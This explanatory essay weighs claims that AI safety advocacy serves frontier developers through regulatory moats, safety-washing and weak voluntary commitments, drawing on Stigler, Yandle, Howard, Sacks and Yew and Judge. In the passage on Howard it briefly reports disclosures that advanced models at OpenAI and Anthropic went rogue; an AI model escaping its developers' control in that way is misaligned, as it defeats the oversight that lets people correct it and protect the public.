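# Regulatory moats and safety-washing: can AI safety advocacy be turned to the advantage of the companies it targets?

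## What the charge of co-optation means

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies and the public that advanced AI could cause severe harm, even human extinction, and that its developers should therefore accept limits. Advocates mainly target the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The charge of co-optation is that these companies have turned the advocacy to their own advantage.

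The puzzle behind the charge is that some of the companies that warn of catastrophe also ask for regulation, which businesses more often resist. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, did so for much of 2026. *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in June he called for government intervention to reduce the risks to the public. In September he proposed that developers slow down together. On 30 November he again urged Congress to act. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes his proposal for five branches of safety regulation covering every frontier developer, some of which Anthropic had already adopted voluntarily, and its chilly reception outside the company. Anthropic's shares rose steeply the same day, according to *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026). The timing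 does not prove that his appeal caused the rise, but it is unlikely to have eased suspicion.

Commentators who agree on little else read such requests as self-serving. The free-market magazine Reason made the charge in a headline, *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026). On the right, the columnist Ann Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, argued that large companies love regulation because it blocks their rivals. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought President Trump was a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but still did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse".

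### Three different charges

These critics make three different complaints. Coulter's is about a regulatory moat, a rule that protects established companies because newcomers find it harder to comply with. The second is that companies make voluntary commitments, public promises that no law requires, so that legislators will put off binding law. The third is that talk of danger and responsibility makes a race to build powerful AI look respectable, and may even advertise the product, since a system that could end the world sounds capable enough to run an office. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) reports that many on the left call this "criti-hype", but argues that the dangers are real. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, extended the complaint to both sides of the industry. He thought their seemingly contradictory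 letters on openness and safety pointed towards the same future.

The moat charge is that the rules are too strong, or at least too burdensome for small companies. The complaints about pledges and about language are that the rules are too weak. So the same evidence can count for one and against another. If a frontier developer lobbies to kill a strict bill, for example, that weakens the moat charge and supports the complaint about pledges.

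A critic can hold both positions without contradiction, because a rule can be both expensive and useless. A mandatory audit, for example, might cost a start-up a lot of money and catch nothing. Dave Karpf comes close to holding both in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He objects that Amodei asks only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage over its competitors, and that Amodei would leave the industry to regulate itself.

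### The measures at issue

Much of the disagreement depends on which kind of measure a speaker has in mind. Licensing requires a company to get a public authority's permission before it trains or releases a model. A transparency law lets the company proceed without permission but requires it to publish its safety plans and report incidents. Under liability rules, a court can order the company to pay for harm it has caused, and that prospect gives the company a reason to take care beforehand. A company can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it chooses.

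The moat charge applies most clearly to licensing, because an authority that grants permission can also refuse it to newcomers. Transparency laws require much less, and in a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei called them the right place to start. His September essay also included a voluntary commitment that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work, modeled on the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that this sort of monitoring does not work without the threat of fines.

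People who want stricter AI laws and people who want no new ones both favor liability, for opposite reasons. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that lawmakers who found Amodei's September proposal too timid wanted liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) also relies on the courts, but he wants no new statute. He argues that the general law on contracts and compensation for harm already covers AI, and that rules written for one technology entrench the incumbents.

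### The economics behind the moat charge

Most versions of the moat charge descend from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that an industry could use the state's power to coerce to obtain cash subsidies, barriers against new entrants, measures that hinder substitute products, or enforced prices. Cash looks the most attractive but is often the least useful, because newcomers arrive to share it. Stigler therefore hypothesised that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Voters seldom stop it, because learning about each favour and voting on it would take more effort than the small cost to any one voter justifies. Applying this reasoning to AI, Dickinson argues that a few large technology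 companies collect the benefits of a badly designed rule while everyone else bears a small share of the cost, so the companies end up shaping rules that legislators meant as constraints on them.

One of Stigler's examples was air travel. From 1938, an airline in the United States needed approval from the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, to open a major route network, and the board had not allowed a single new trunk carrier by the time he wrote his article. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) extends the period to forty years and presents it as a warning about AI companies. Coulter adds that the established airlines defended the restriction on safety grounds, saying that competition would force carriers to cut corners, yet both fares and the number of fatal crashes fell after deregulation in 1978. However, Congress ended only the board's control over routes and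 fares, and left the Federal Aviation Administration's safety standards for aircraft and crews in force. The history is therefore evidence against letting an agency choose who may compete, but it is much less informative about technical standards that apply to all competitors.

Stigler's own evidence was also more mixed than his slogan suggests. He examined the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. For four-wheeled lorries, the limits were looser where farmers owned many of them, where the average rail journey was long (so that lorries threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states. The first two reflect private interests, while road quality is at least partly a public concern. Stigler also observed that politics can favour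 small firms. The oil import quotas of 1959 were equal to 11.4 per cent of daily input for the smallest refineries and 3.8 per cent for the largest.

Later scholars narrowed Stigler's claim. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have identified him with it ever since. An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts his most famous sentence first among the article's faults, because it overclaims. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder reading, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which a big company can afford far more easily than a small innovator can. The American banking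 reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, and their costs drove many small banks out. Peltzman's version suits AI better than Stigler's because it does not require believing that the safety problem is invented.

The word "capture" is also disputed. In the strict sense, an industry captures an existing agency by winning over the officials who enforce the law. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the term is too kind, because big business is "the father of the regulations" and so has no need to capture them. The broader sense, in which regulation comes to favour the industry's interests at any stage, covers both cases.

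None of this explains why the public would go along. *Bootleggers and Baptists* offered an answer in 1983, when its author, Bruce Yandle, was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Some years earlier, he had reviewed the cost of proposed federal rules. He expected businesses to welcome his help, but found that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of the rules. He explained this with a parable about laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act, the bootleggers gain customers, and the regulator gets a law that is easy to administer. Yandle thought these alliances worked best when they addressed a real public concern, and that they made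 a rule very hard to repeal.

Yandle has since applied the parable to AI. His author page at Reason, *Bruce Yandle*, lists an article that calls AI regulation a "Baptists and bootleggers" problem. The parable assumes two groups of people, which in AI would seem to be safety researchers as the Baptists and frontier developers as the bootleggers. But one person may belong to both groups, such as a company head who fears the technology and also sells it.

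*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a firm can profit from a rule. If the firm raises its competitors' costs, it can profit at once, even if they stay in business, because high-cost rivals produce less and prices rise. Trying to ruin them by selling below cost, by contrast, loses money until they give up. A compulsory product standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to a large firm that already meets it.

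Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm gains from a rule if the market price rises by more than its own average cost does. With its output held fixed, their equations imply:

price rise = ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε is the responsiveness of demand to price, and εₛ is the responsiveness of the small firms' supply to price. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule adds $5 to the small firms' marginal cost and $1 to the dominant firm's average cost, that the dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, and that εₛ is 1. If few customers leave when the price rises (ε = 0.5), the price goes up by $2.22 and the dominant firm's profit increases. If many leave (ε = 2), the price goes up by only 83 cents and the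 dominant firm's profit falls. Showing that compliance hurts small firms more is therefore not enough to establish a moat. It also matters whether customers can go elsewhere, for instance to a foreign open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) that the rule does not reach.

Much of the cost of complying with AI safety rules is probably fixed, since a developer writes one safety plan whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. In *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak find that, across a wide range of models of competition among a few firms, a well-placed firm can profit from higher fixed costs because some rivals leave the market. This can happen even when the firm's own fixed costs rise as much as its rivals' or more. A large compliance bill therefore doesn't prove that a rule hurts a frontier developer.

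### Where the word "safety-washing" comes from

The complaint about language comes instead from environmental campaigning. Greenwashing means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Critics of technology companies adapted the word to "ethics-washing", for firms that profess ethical principles without acting on them. Safety-washing similarly means presenting a company, product or result as safer, or more useful to safety, than it is.

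Adam Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, a short July post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He drew an analogy to a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which he said spent little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them. His AI example was a new company that was training models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He offered the name because he thought it would make the practice easier to notice. A commenter remembered hearing the term often in AI ethics circles in 2018, so Scholl was probably not the first to use it.

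A second post, on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, listed ways a company might safety-wash, such as choosing whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or publicising its safety team while giving the team little power. Among the harms it listed were a false sense of security and a weaker incentive to improve safety, since a company that can get credit through announcements has less reason to do the work. One reader objected to the analogy with greenwashing because anyone can measure a firm's carbon emissions, while researchers disagree about what makes AI safe. The reader warned that the accusation could be used to attack people who prefer another approach. Ren and colleagues later used the term in research on safety benchmarks. Both forum posts came from people who wanted AI companies to do more safety work, so the term originated on the "too weak" side of the argument.

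### Motive and effect

Disputes about co-optation often become disputes about sincerity. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the cynical stories outright, partly because the company leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had AI companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. That is good evidence about what they believe, but it has little bearing on who gains from a particular rule. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but still makes the charge, saying that the proposals all benefit Anthropic.

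Both writers could be right. Someone who believes in a certain way of testing models will introduce it at his own company and then ask the government to require it of everybody. His company has already paid for the tests and its rivals have not, so the requirement may create a moat even though he acted in good faith throughout.

A measure can also do good when the company behind it has selfish motives. Coulter cites the tobacco company Philip Morris, which had half of the American cigarette market and lobbied hard for a law against free samples, billboards and branded merchandise, the tools a new brand would need. Even if its motives were as low as she thinks, a ban on free cigarettes might both protect the Marlboro brand and reduce smoking, and only the second effect matters to whether a legislator should vote for it. Scholl similarly guesses that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their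 towels do the environment a little good, whatever the hotel's reasons for putting them up.

To judge a rule, then, one has to ask whom it keeps out, what it costs them and how much harm it prevents. Proving capture takes further tests. Motive still helps predict what a company will do once a rule starts to cost it money. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals when they get in its way. If Alexander is right about the leaders' convictions, the company should sometimes support a rule that hurts it.

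## The view that safety rules protect the largest companies

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued early and at length that safety rules protect the largest companies in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models, an authority to enforce them, and possibly licences to release or even develop such models. He noted that many of its authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations that those companies' investors funded.

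Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a narrow service built on it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. People inside the company can still retrain the full model, study its workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Under licensing, a newcomer would also need permission to build a model as good as the best existing one. He thought the board granting permission might become "the most powerful group in the world".

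He also expected models to leak despite the controls. A model is a file of numbers, which a bribed employee could copy. Training GPT-4 had perhaps cost $100 million, which many large firms and most governments could afford, and volunteers could train a model by pooling the graphics cards in their gaming computers. Stopping all this would require surveillance of personal computers. Howard worried that a few companies would monopolise the technology even if it spread, because he expected companies, governments and criminals to end up with full models while everyone else made do with the restricted service.

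Howard's case does not depend on dismissing the danger, so showing that the risks are serious does not refute it. If AI progress stalled, he wrote, the proposed rules might let a few companies capture a fairly valuable market, and "we can live with it". His main worry was that AI would become enormously powerful, because unequal access would matter most then. The dispute is over whether spreading powerful AI is safer than containing it, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) found the heads of the leading companies still divided on this in August 2026.

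Howard wanted governments to regulate uses of AI, such as in medicine, and to make people disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. He reasoned that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. That premise looks weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed, according to Axios, that advanced models of theirs went rogue. A rule that applies only to a customer's use may come too late in such cases. Howard also thought there was time to wait, citing an estimate that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent. Progress since 2023 has made that estimate hard to defend.

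### From open-source developers to the White House

Other prominent people in technology made similar complaints in 2023. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's parable to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His bootleggers were company heads who wanted protection from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He thought that a few companies would control AI if they succeeded.

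Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects more generally to rules that require permission in advance. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he repeated the complaint that AI companies want the law to build "a broader regulatory moat around their castle" and preserve their market power. He would require prior approval only where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports that he also thought catching unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and doubted that China would follow the same rules. His favourite warning is nuclear power, which he says was regulated out of existence through excessive precaution. If he is right, nuclear power shows that rules can stifle a technology, but it doesn't show that they protect established companies, since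 the established nuclear companies lost out too.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called himself "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*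 (Nolan, 2025) describes a rebuttal from Amodei and support from Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Sacks's post offered no evidence of a strategy beyond Clark's essay, which Clark could have written whether he was sincerely afraid or trying to influence regulation for Anthropic's benefit.

Joe Lonsdale is harder to dismiss as a rival, because he owns part of Anthropic. *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 he criticised people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI for funding outside groups that campaign for stronger AI regulation. He thought this could help a few leading companies shape the industry's rules. "We don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", he said, in remarks that Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) also carried. He granted that safety was "a real thing", but his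 complaint is partly about who writes the rules, so it would apply even to a rule that cost small companies nothing.

### Why AI might be prone to capture

Thomas Metcalf, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, developed the academic version of the argument. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), he began with surveys in which between 62 and 79 per cent of people supported safety rules. He then argued that rules on new technology are susceptible to capture, which he defined as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly.

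According to Dickinson's summary of the paper, three features make AI especially susceptible. The technology changes quickly, so legislators' understanding soon goes out of date. The companies know far more about it than the regulators, who have to ask them for help. Resources are concentrated in a few firms, which can afford to lobby on every detail. Dickinson adds that hiring specialists would not entirely close the gap in knowledge. An official may understand machine learning well and still not know how a particular company adjusts its models after release or how its customers behave.

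Metcalf predicted that captured safety rules would entrench the leading companies, weaken competition and create unjust barriers, harming smaller developers and the public. He found several proposed remedies inadequate. He still argued for caution in designing safety rules, and thought the process of making them mattered as much as their aims.

The evidence on concentration is less clear than this suggests. In an essay on bootleggers and Baptists, the R Street Institute describes a competitive market in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, another ten are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. The essay treats this competition as a motive for capture, since companies under pressure may turn to the state for relief. The concentrated resources that Metcalf describes give them the means. Both may be true, but if capture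 can be predicted from either concentration or competition, the theory needs support from the details of actual rules.

### How a safety rule could become a moat

Fixed compliance costs are the most familiar mechanism. If a safety plan, an audit and the necessary lawyers cost $2 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 million spends 20% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.02%. Amodei answered this objection in August 2026, during the dispute that Kahn (2026) covers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* According to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026), he wrote that the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below set levels of revenue or training spending. A critic can reply that the exemption ends just as a start-up becomes a serious competitor. But a company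 that can spend $100 million on training one model can probably find another $2 million, so the objection depends on how large the compliance costs are.

A queue for approval can hurt a newcomer even if the application is free. An established company keeps selling its existing models while it waits. A start-up with $50 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month would spend $30 million during a six-month wait before earning anything, and by then its model may be out of date. Investors who foresee this may never fund it. But the leading companies release new models often and would have to queue for each of them, which could give rivals time to catch up. The queue protects established companies most if the authority examines newcomers more slowly than companies it already knows.

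Incumbents can also gain if their own methods become the standard. Dickinson argues that large companies present their internal practices as best practice, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or a differently designed system will struggle to match them. *Frontier AI Regulation* itself acknowledged that rules may favour the industry because regulators often need expertise that private companies hold, and that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies.

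Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed through their own bill to head it off, using some language from lobbyists and industry insiders. The companies tried to shape the bill rather than defeat it. An early draft defined personal information so broadly that it threatened many small advertising firms, while leaving the dominant platforms room to argue that the rules did not cover them. California's attorney general expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. But much of what Dickinson describes is the industry weakening the law, and he accepts that the law expanded people's rights. The case is mixed, because large companies got both softer rules and an advantage over small ones.

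The objection from open-weight developers is different, because more money would not help them comply. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer, fix a fault or switch the model off, but a developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this to the copies. Howard pointed out that even if an open model had the same design and training data as an approved closed one, its developer could never offer the same guarantee, since anyone could retrain it for another purpose. A rule that requires such a guarantee amounts to a ban on releasing the weights, even if it never mentions them. *Frontier AI Regulation* explicitly suggested that it might be prudent not to open-source dangerous capabilities until developers could show how to deploy them safely.

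Howard's supporters say that such a ban would also lose the safety benefits of openness. Outside researchers can inspect an open model for weaknesses, and defenders can use it without a large company's permission. This argument is good when a model's worst uses are tolerable. But if an open model could help someone make a weapon, nobody can recall it if the tests were wrong. Because the heavier burden on open developers follows from that danger, a rule that falls hardest on open-weight models may be justified even if it favours their closed competitors.

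Fear persuades legislators and voters to accept these costs. Sacks and Ng both think companies spread it deliberately. The R Street Institute argues more cautiously that safety advocates' warnings steer officials towards possible harms and away from other ways of seeing the technology. It cites a Pew poll in which 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25 per cent said the same of its benefits. Such fears give company lobbyists the same cover that Yandle's Baptists gave the bootleggers. But fear is hard to control as a way of selling regulation, because a frightened legislature may ban the product instead of passing a licensing law that suits Anthropic.

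### From gaining to designing

These mechanisms show how large companies could gain from certain rules. Sacks goes further and says that Anthropic is pursuing that gain. The Washington Examiner's *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) likewise says the company favours regulations it believes will protect its position and profits. This claim about motive is the weakest step in the argument, because gaining from a rule doesn't show that a company sought it. A maker of smoke alarms gains when a city requires them in every flat, whether or not it had anything to do with the law.

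Some people who hold this view answer that they do not need to prove a conspiracy. The R Street Institute says that many safety advocates are undoubtedly sincere and that companies may share their concerns. But if the resulting rules still burden small firms most, it argues, consumers are no better off than if the industry had lobbied for those rules directly. Dickinson likewise says that California's privacy law need not have involved bad faith, because businesses were defending their interests and legislators were seeking advice from the people who understood the industry.

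That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't support Sacks's claim about a strategy. It replaces an accusation against a company with a prediction about a rule, which critics then have to test against the rule's terms. It also uses "capture" more broadly than Metcalf does. His definition requires powerful organisations to use their power for unjust gain, so it excludes a rule that helps them by accident.

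Some evidence comes closer to showing that companies deliberately seek rules that protect them. Dickinson cites a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-controlled and recommended that the US government ban its models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and competes with OpenAI on price, so OpenAI stood to gain directly from a ban. But OpenAI based its argument on DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state, so the letter is weak evidence about whether companies designed the safety rules that apply to everyone.

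Experts on AI policy also tend to expect companies to use their influence against strict regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel for industry influence, and nine named information management, much as Dickinson would predict. They mainly worried that companies would use these channels to get no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favor some policy goals too heavily over others.

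### The critics' own interests

Several of the people who accuse AI companies of self-interest have money at stake too. Sacks and Andreessen are venture capitalists, and Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI start-ups, which would have to pay to comply with new rules or wait for approval. Ng runs a fund that builds such companies. When LeCun made his accusation, his employer was giving away the weights of its Llama models while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sold access to closed ones. Amodei, on the other side, owns shares in Anthropic. Neither side is disinterested, but that doesn't make either side's arguments wrong.

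Lonsdale's interests are more mixed. If he is right that stricter rules would entrench Anthropic, they should also raise the value of his stake in it, which makes his warning against them somewhat more credible. But he also founded the venture firm 8VC, and he discloses in *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups* that he is an entrepreneur and investor in many other AI companies. The same rules might well make it harder for those companies to compete.

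## The view that safety talk gives cover for weak rules and for racing

Howard and Sacks dislike safety rules because the rules might burden small developers. Other critics would welcome such rules, and complain that companies use safety work and safety talk to avoid them. Some of these critics study corporate power and the harm AI already does. Others expect AI to cause a catastrophe and want its development to stop or pause. The two groups disagree about how dangerous AI is, but agree that frontier developers gain more freedom and goodwill than they deserve by looking responsible.

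### Safety measures as a way around the law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue in detail that technical safety measures can weaken the law. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 analysis of how the designers of file-sharing networks used software to escape copyright law. Wu thought a company could reduce the burden of a law either by avoidance, which means arranging its activities so that the law does not apply or breaches are hard to detect, or by changing the law, mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that six kinds of AI technique can help companies do one or the other.

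Encryption, federated learning and synthetic data can help a company avoid existing law. Companies can argue that privacy law does not cover encrypted records, because nobody can identify a person from them. Google made a similar point about a 2018 deal with Mastercard that used encrypted matching to learn whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought something in a shop. Federated learning trains a model on users' own devices and collects only the resulting updates. Google told the European Commission in 2021 that such techniques would make it impossible to comply with draft rules on datasets for some systems, since the company would never handle the data directly. Synthetic data is generated by a model, so it may contain no real person's details and no human author's work, even if the model learned from both.

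The other three techniques are open models, evaluations and alignment. They are closer to what most people mean by AI safety, and Yew and Judge think companies use them to shape future law. Companies say open models help research and innovation, then ask for exemptions on that ground. Google wanted the European Union's AI Act to leave out open-source software, and the final law exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or disclosure rules. This example fits poorly with the charge that companies use regulation as a moat, since the exemption also spares the volunteers whom Howard wanted to protect.

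Frontier developers base their voluntary policies on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. If a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, the company promises to adopt a matching safeguard. The promise means little unless the tests are reliable, and Anthropic says its own provide "strong evidence" of a model's skill. Yet when governments consider binding rules, companies call the science of evaluation "nascent". OpenAI did so in 2023, and in 2024 Amodei gave this as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively or too early in California. An immature science needs more research, which the companies help to fund, and that research then makes their voluntary policies look more rigorous. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn off ground to control where a larger fire can go.

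Amodei's argument has some merit, because a statute might have preserved bad tests for years, while a company can revise its own policy quickly. But if the tests are too immature for a law, they are also too immature to justify confidence in a voluntary policy that relies on them. That is a better reason to let a regulator update the tests than to have no regulator. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a related complaint from the New York legislator Alex Bores, who in September 2026 pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards governments had yet to require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

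Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is the weakest of the six cases. Companies emphasise methods in which one AI system supervises another. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model checks outputs against written principles. Yew and Judge think this emphasis hides the people who label data and test models, and makes it harder to decide who is liable when something goes wrong. As evidence of an effect on government, they cite the European Parliament's archive unit, which wrote that Constitutional AI "ensures" that a system follows its rules. The wording was careless, but no law changed because of it.

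Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people. An encrypted messaging service can keep out criminals and also spare its owner the cost of answering subpoenas. Yew and Judge show convincingly that companies have made these arguments, but they show less often that the arguments worked. Google got much of what it wanted on open source, for example, but the final AI Act has no explicit exemption for privacy techniques.

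Weak law may also make safety work harder inside companies. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. These workers had little authority over products, so they relied mostly on persuasion. They could win changes by presenting them as product quality or as a response to regulation, but struggled to win any others. If safety teams at frontier developers are in a similar position, a company that persuades legislators to delay regulation also deprives its own safety staff of one of their best arguments.

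A weak law may even be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) mathematically models a general-purpose developer and the specialists who adapt its system for particular uses. When a regulator sets a low safety standard for the specialists alone, overall safety can fall, presumably because the developer leaves more of the safety work to them. Suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists improve safety and performance. This result is a reason for caution about Howard's proposal to regulate uses but not AI models, though it depends on assumptions about how companies respond.

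### Whether talk of extinction distracts lawmakers

Critics who study present harms also object that hearings about superintelligence leave legislators less time for biased hiring software or the working conditions of data labellers. A company may prefer to discuss superintelligence because rules about it cost the company nothing today. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argued that governments and corporations dominated the discussion of AI safety, that this discussion had already made some regulation worse, and that it could give exploitative systems "a veneer of safety". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points to the agreements on research and testing that the US government's AI Safety Institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In that report, critics of the AI Safety Institute took the agreements as a sign that industry had persuaded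 the government to defer to its expertise.

If talk of catastrophe crowded out attention to present harms, the effect might appear in what researchers study. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the technical documents of seven families of models from 2022 to 2025, along with titles and abstracts from leading AI conferences. Developers treated discrimination and hate speech as a main concern from the beginning, while weapons and cyberattacks gained attention mostly in the last two years. At the conferences, false information and discrimination remained the largest safety topics, well ahead of malicious use. This is evidence against crowding out in research, but the search did not cover loss of control over AI and provides little evidence about how legislators spend their time.

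Chalkidis and Søgaard did find one badly neglected group of present harms. Only 10 of about 18,000 conference articles in 2025 dealt with AI's effects on users' minds, such as addiction or the loss of skills. They suggest several reasons for the neglect, including the industry's hold on academic research and the lack of profit in persuading customers to use a product less. Those two reasons support the complaint about corporate power, but Chalkidis and Søgaard don't list fear of extinction as a cause.

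Some critics go further and call the warnings a publicity stunt. David Krueger, an AI researcher, answered this charge much as Alexander did when he testified to Canadian parliamentarians, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, though he allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. Even sincere warnings can still use up a legislature's time.

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* makes a better reply, that both camps face the same opponents. Its examples include Andreessen's lobbyists, about ten full-time AI lobbyists for IBM, and thirty lobbyists at Meta. Both camps also need regulators to have many of the same powers. A regulator that can demand test results, send in auditors, protect whistleblowers and impose fines could use those powers against a hiring model that rejects women or a model that helps someone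 make a pathogen.

The overlap is incomplete, however. A law that applies only above a high threshold of training computation will miss a facial recognition system that took little computation to train, and a safety plan for frontier models does not help someone whose loan application is wrongly rejected by a bank's software. The distraction argument is therefore strongest against narrow laws on catastrophe, especially when legislators pass one instead of a broader law.

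### Safety as a banner for the race

Critics who fear extinction make a harsher charge. *The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, argues that the companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across intellectual work, have co-opted many safety and governance efforts. *The Race to AGI*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the race, likewise accuses the companies of capturing regulation "under cover of self-regulation". On this view, a reputation for safety helps a company get what it needs to race, above all skilled staff, money and political trust.

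Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, argues in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that OpenAI once attracted talented staff through its non-profit structure, and that Anthropic now attracts them by saying in public what people worried about AI want to hear. Anthropic does employ many such people. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, left to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. By 28 July 2026, 533 of the 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier developers, worked at Anthropic, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). But the signatures also show that joining the company has not silenced these employees, and the list gives no evidence of where they would have worked otherwise.

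Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that observers grade Anthropic on a curve. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Yet he told Congress that AI models are like cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a company that feels forced to race should beg world leaders to stop everybody. Amodei has since moved some way towards their position by asking for regulation and a joint slowdown, but he has not asked for an end to the race.

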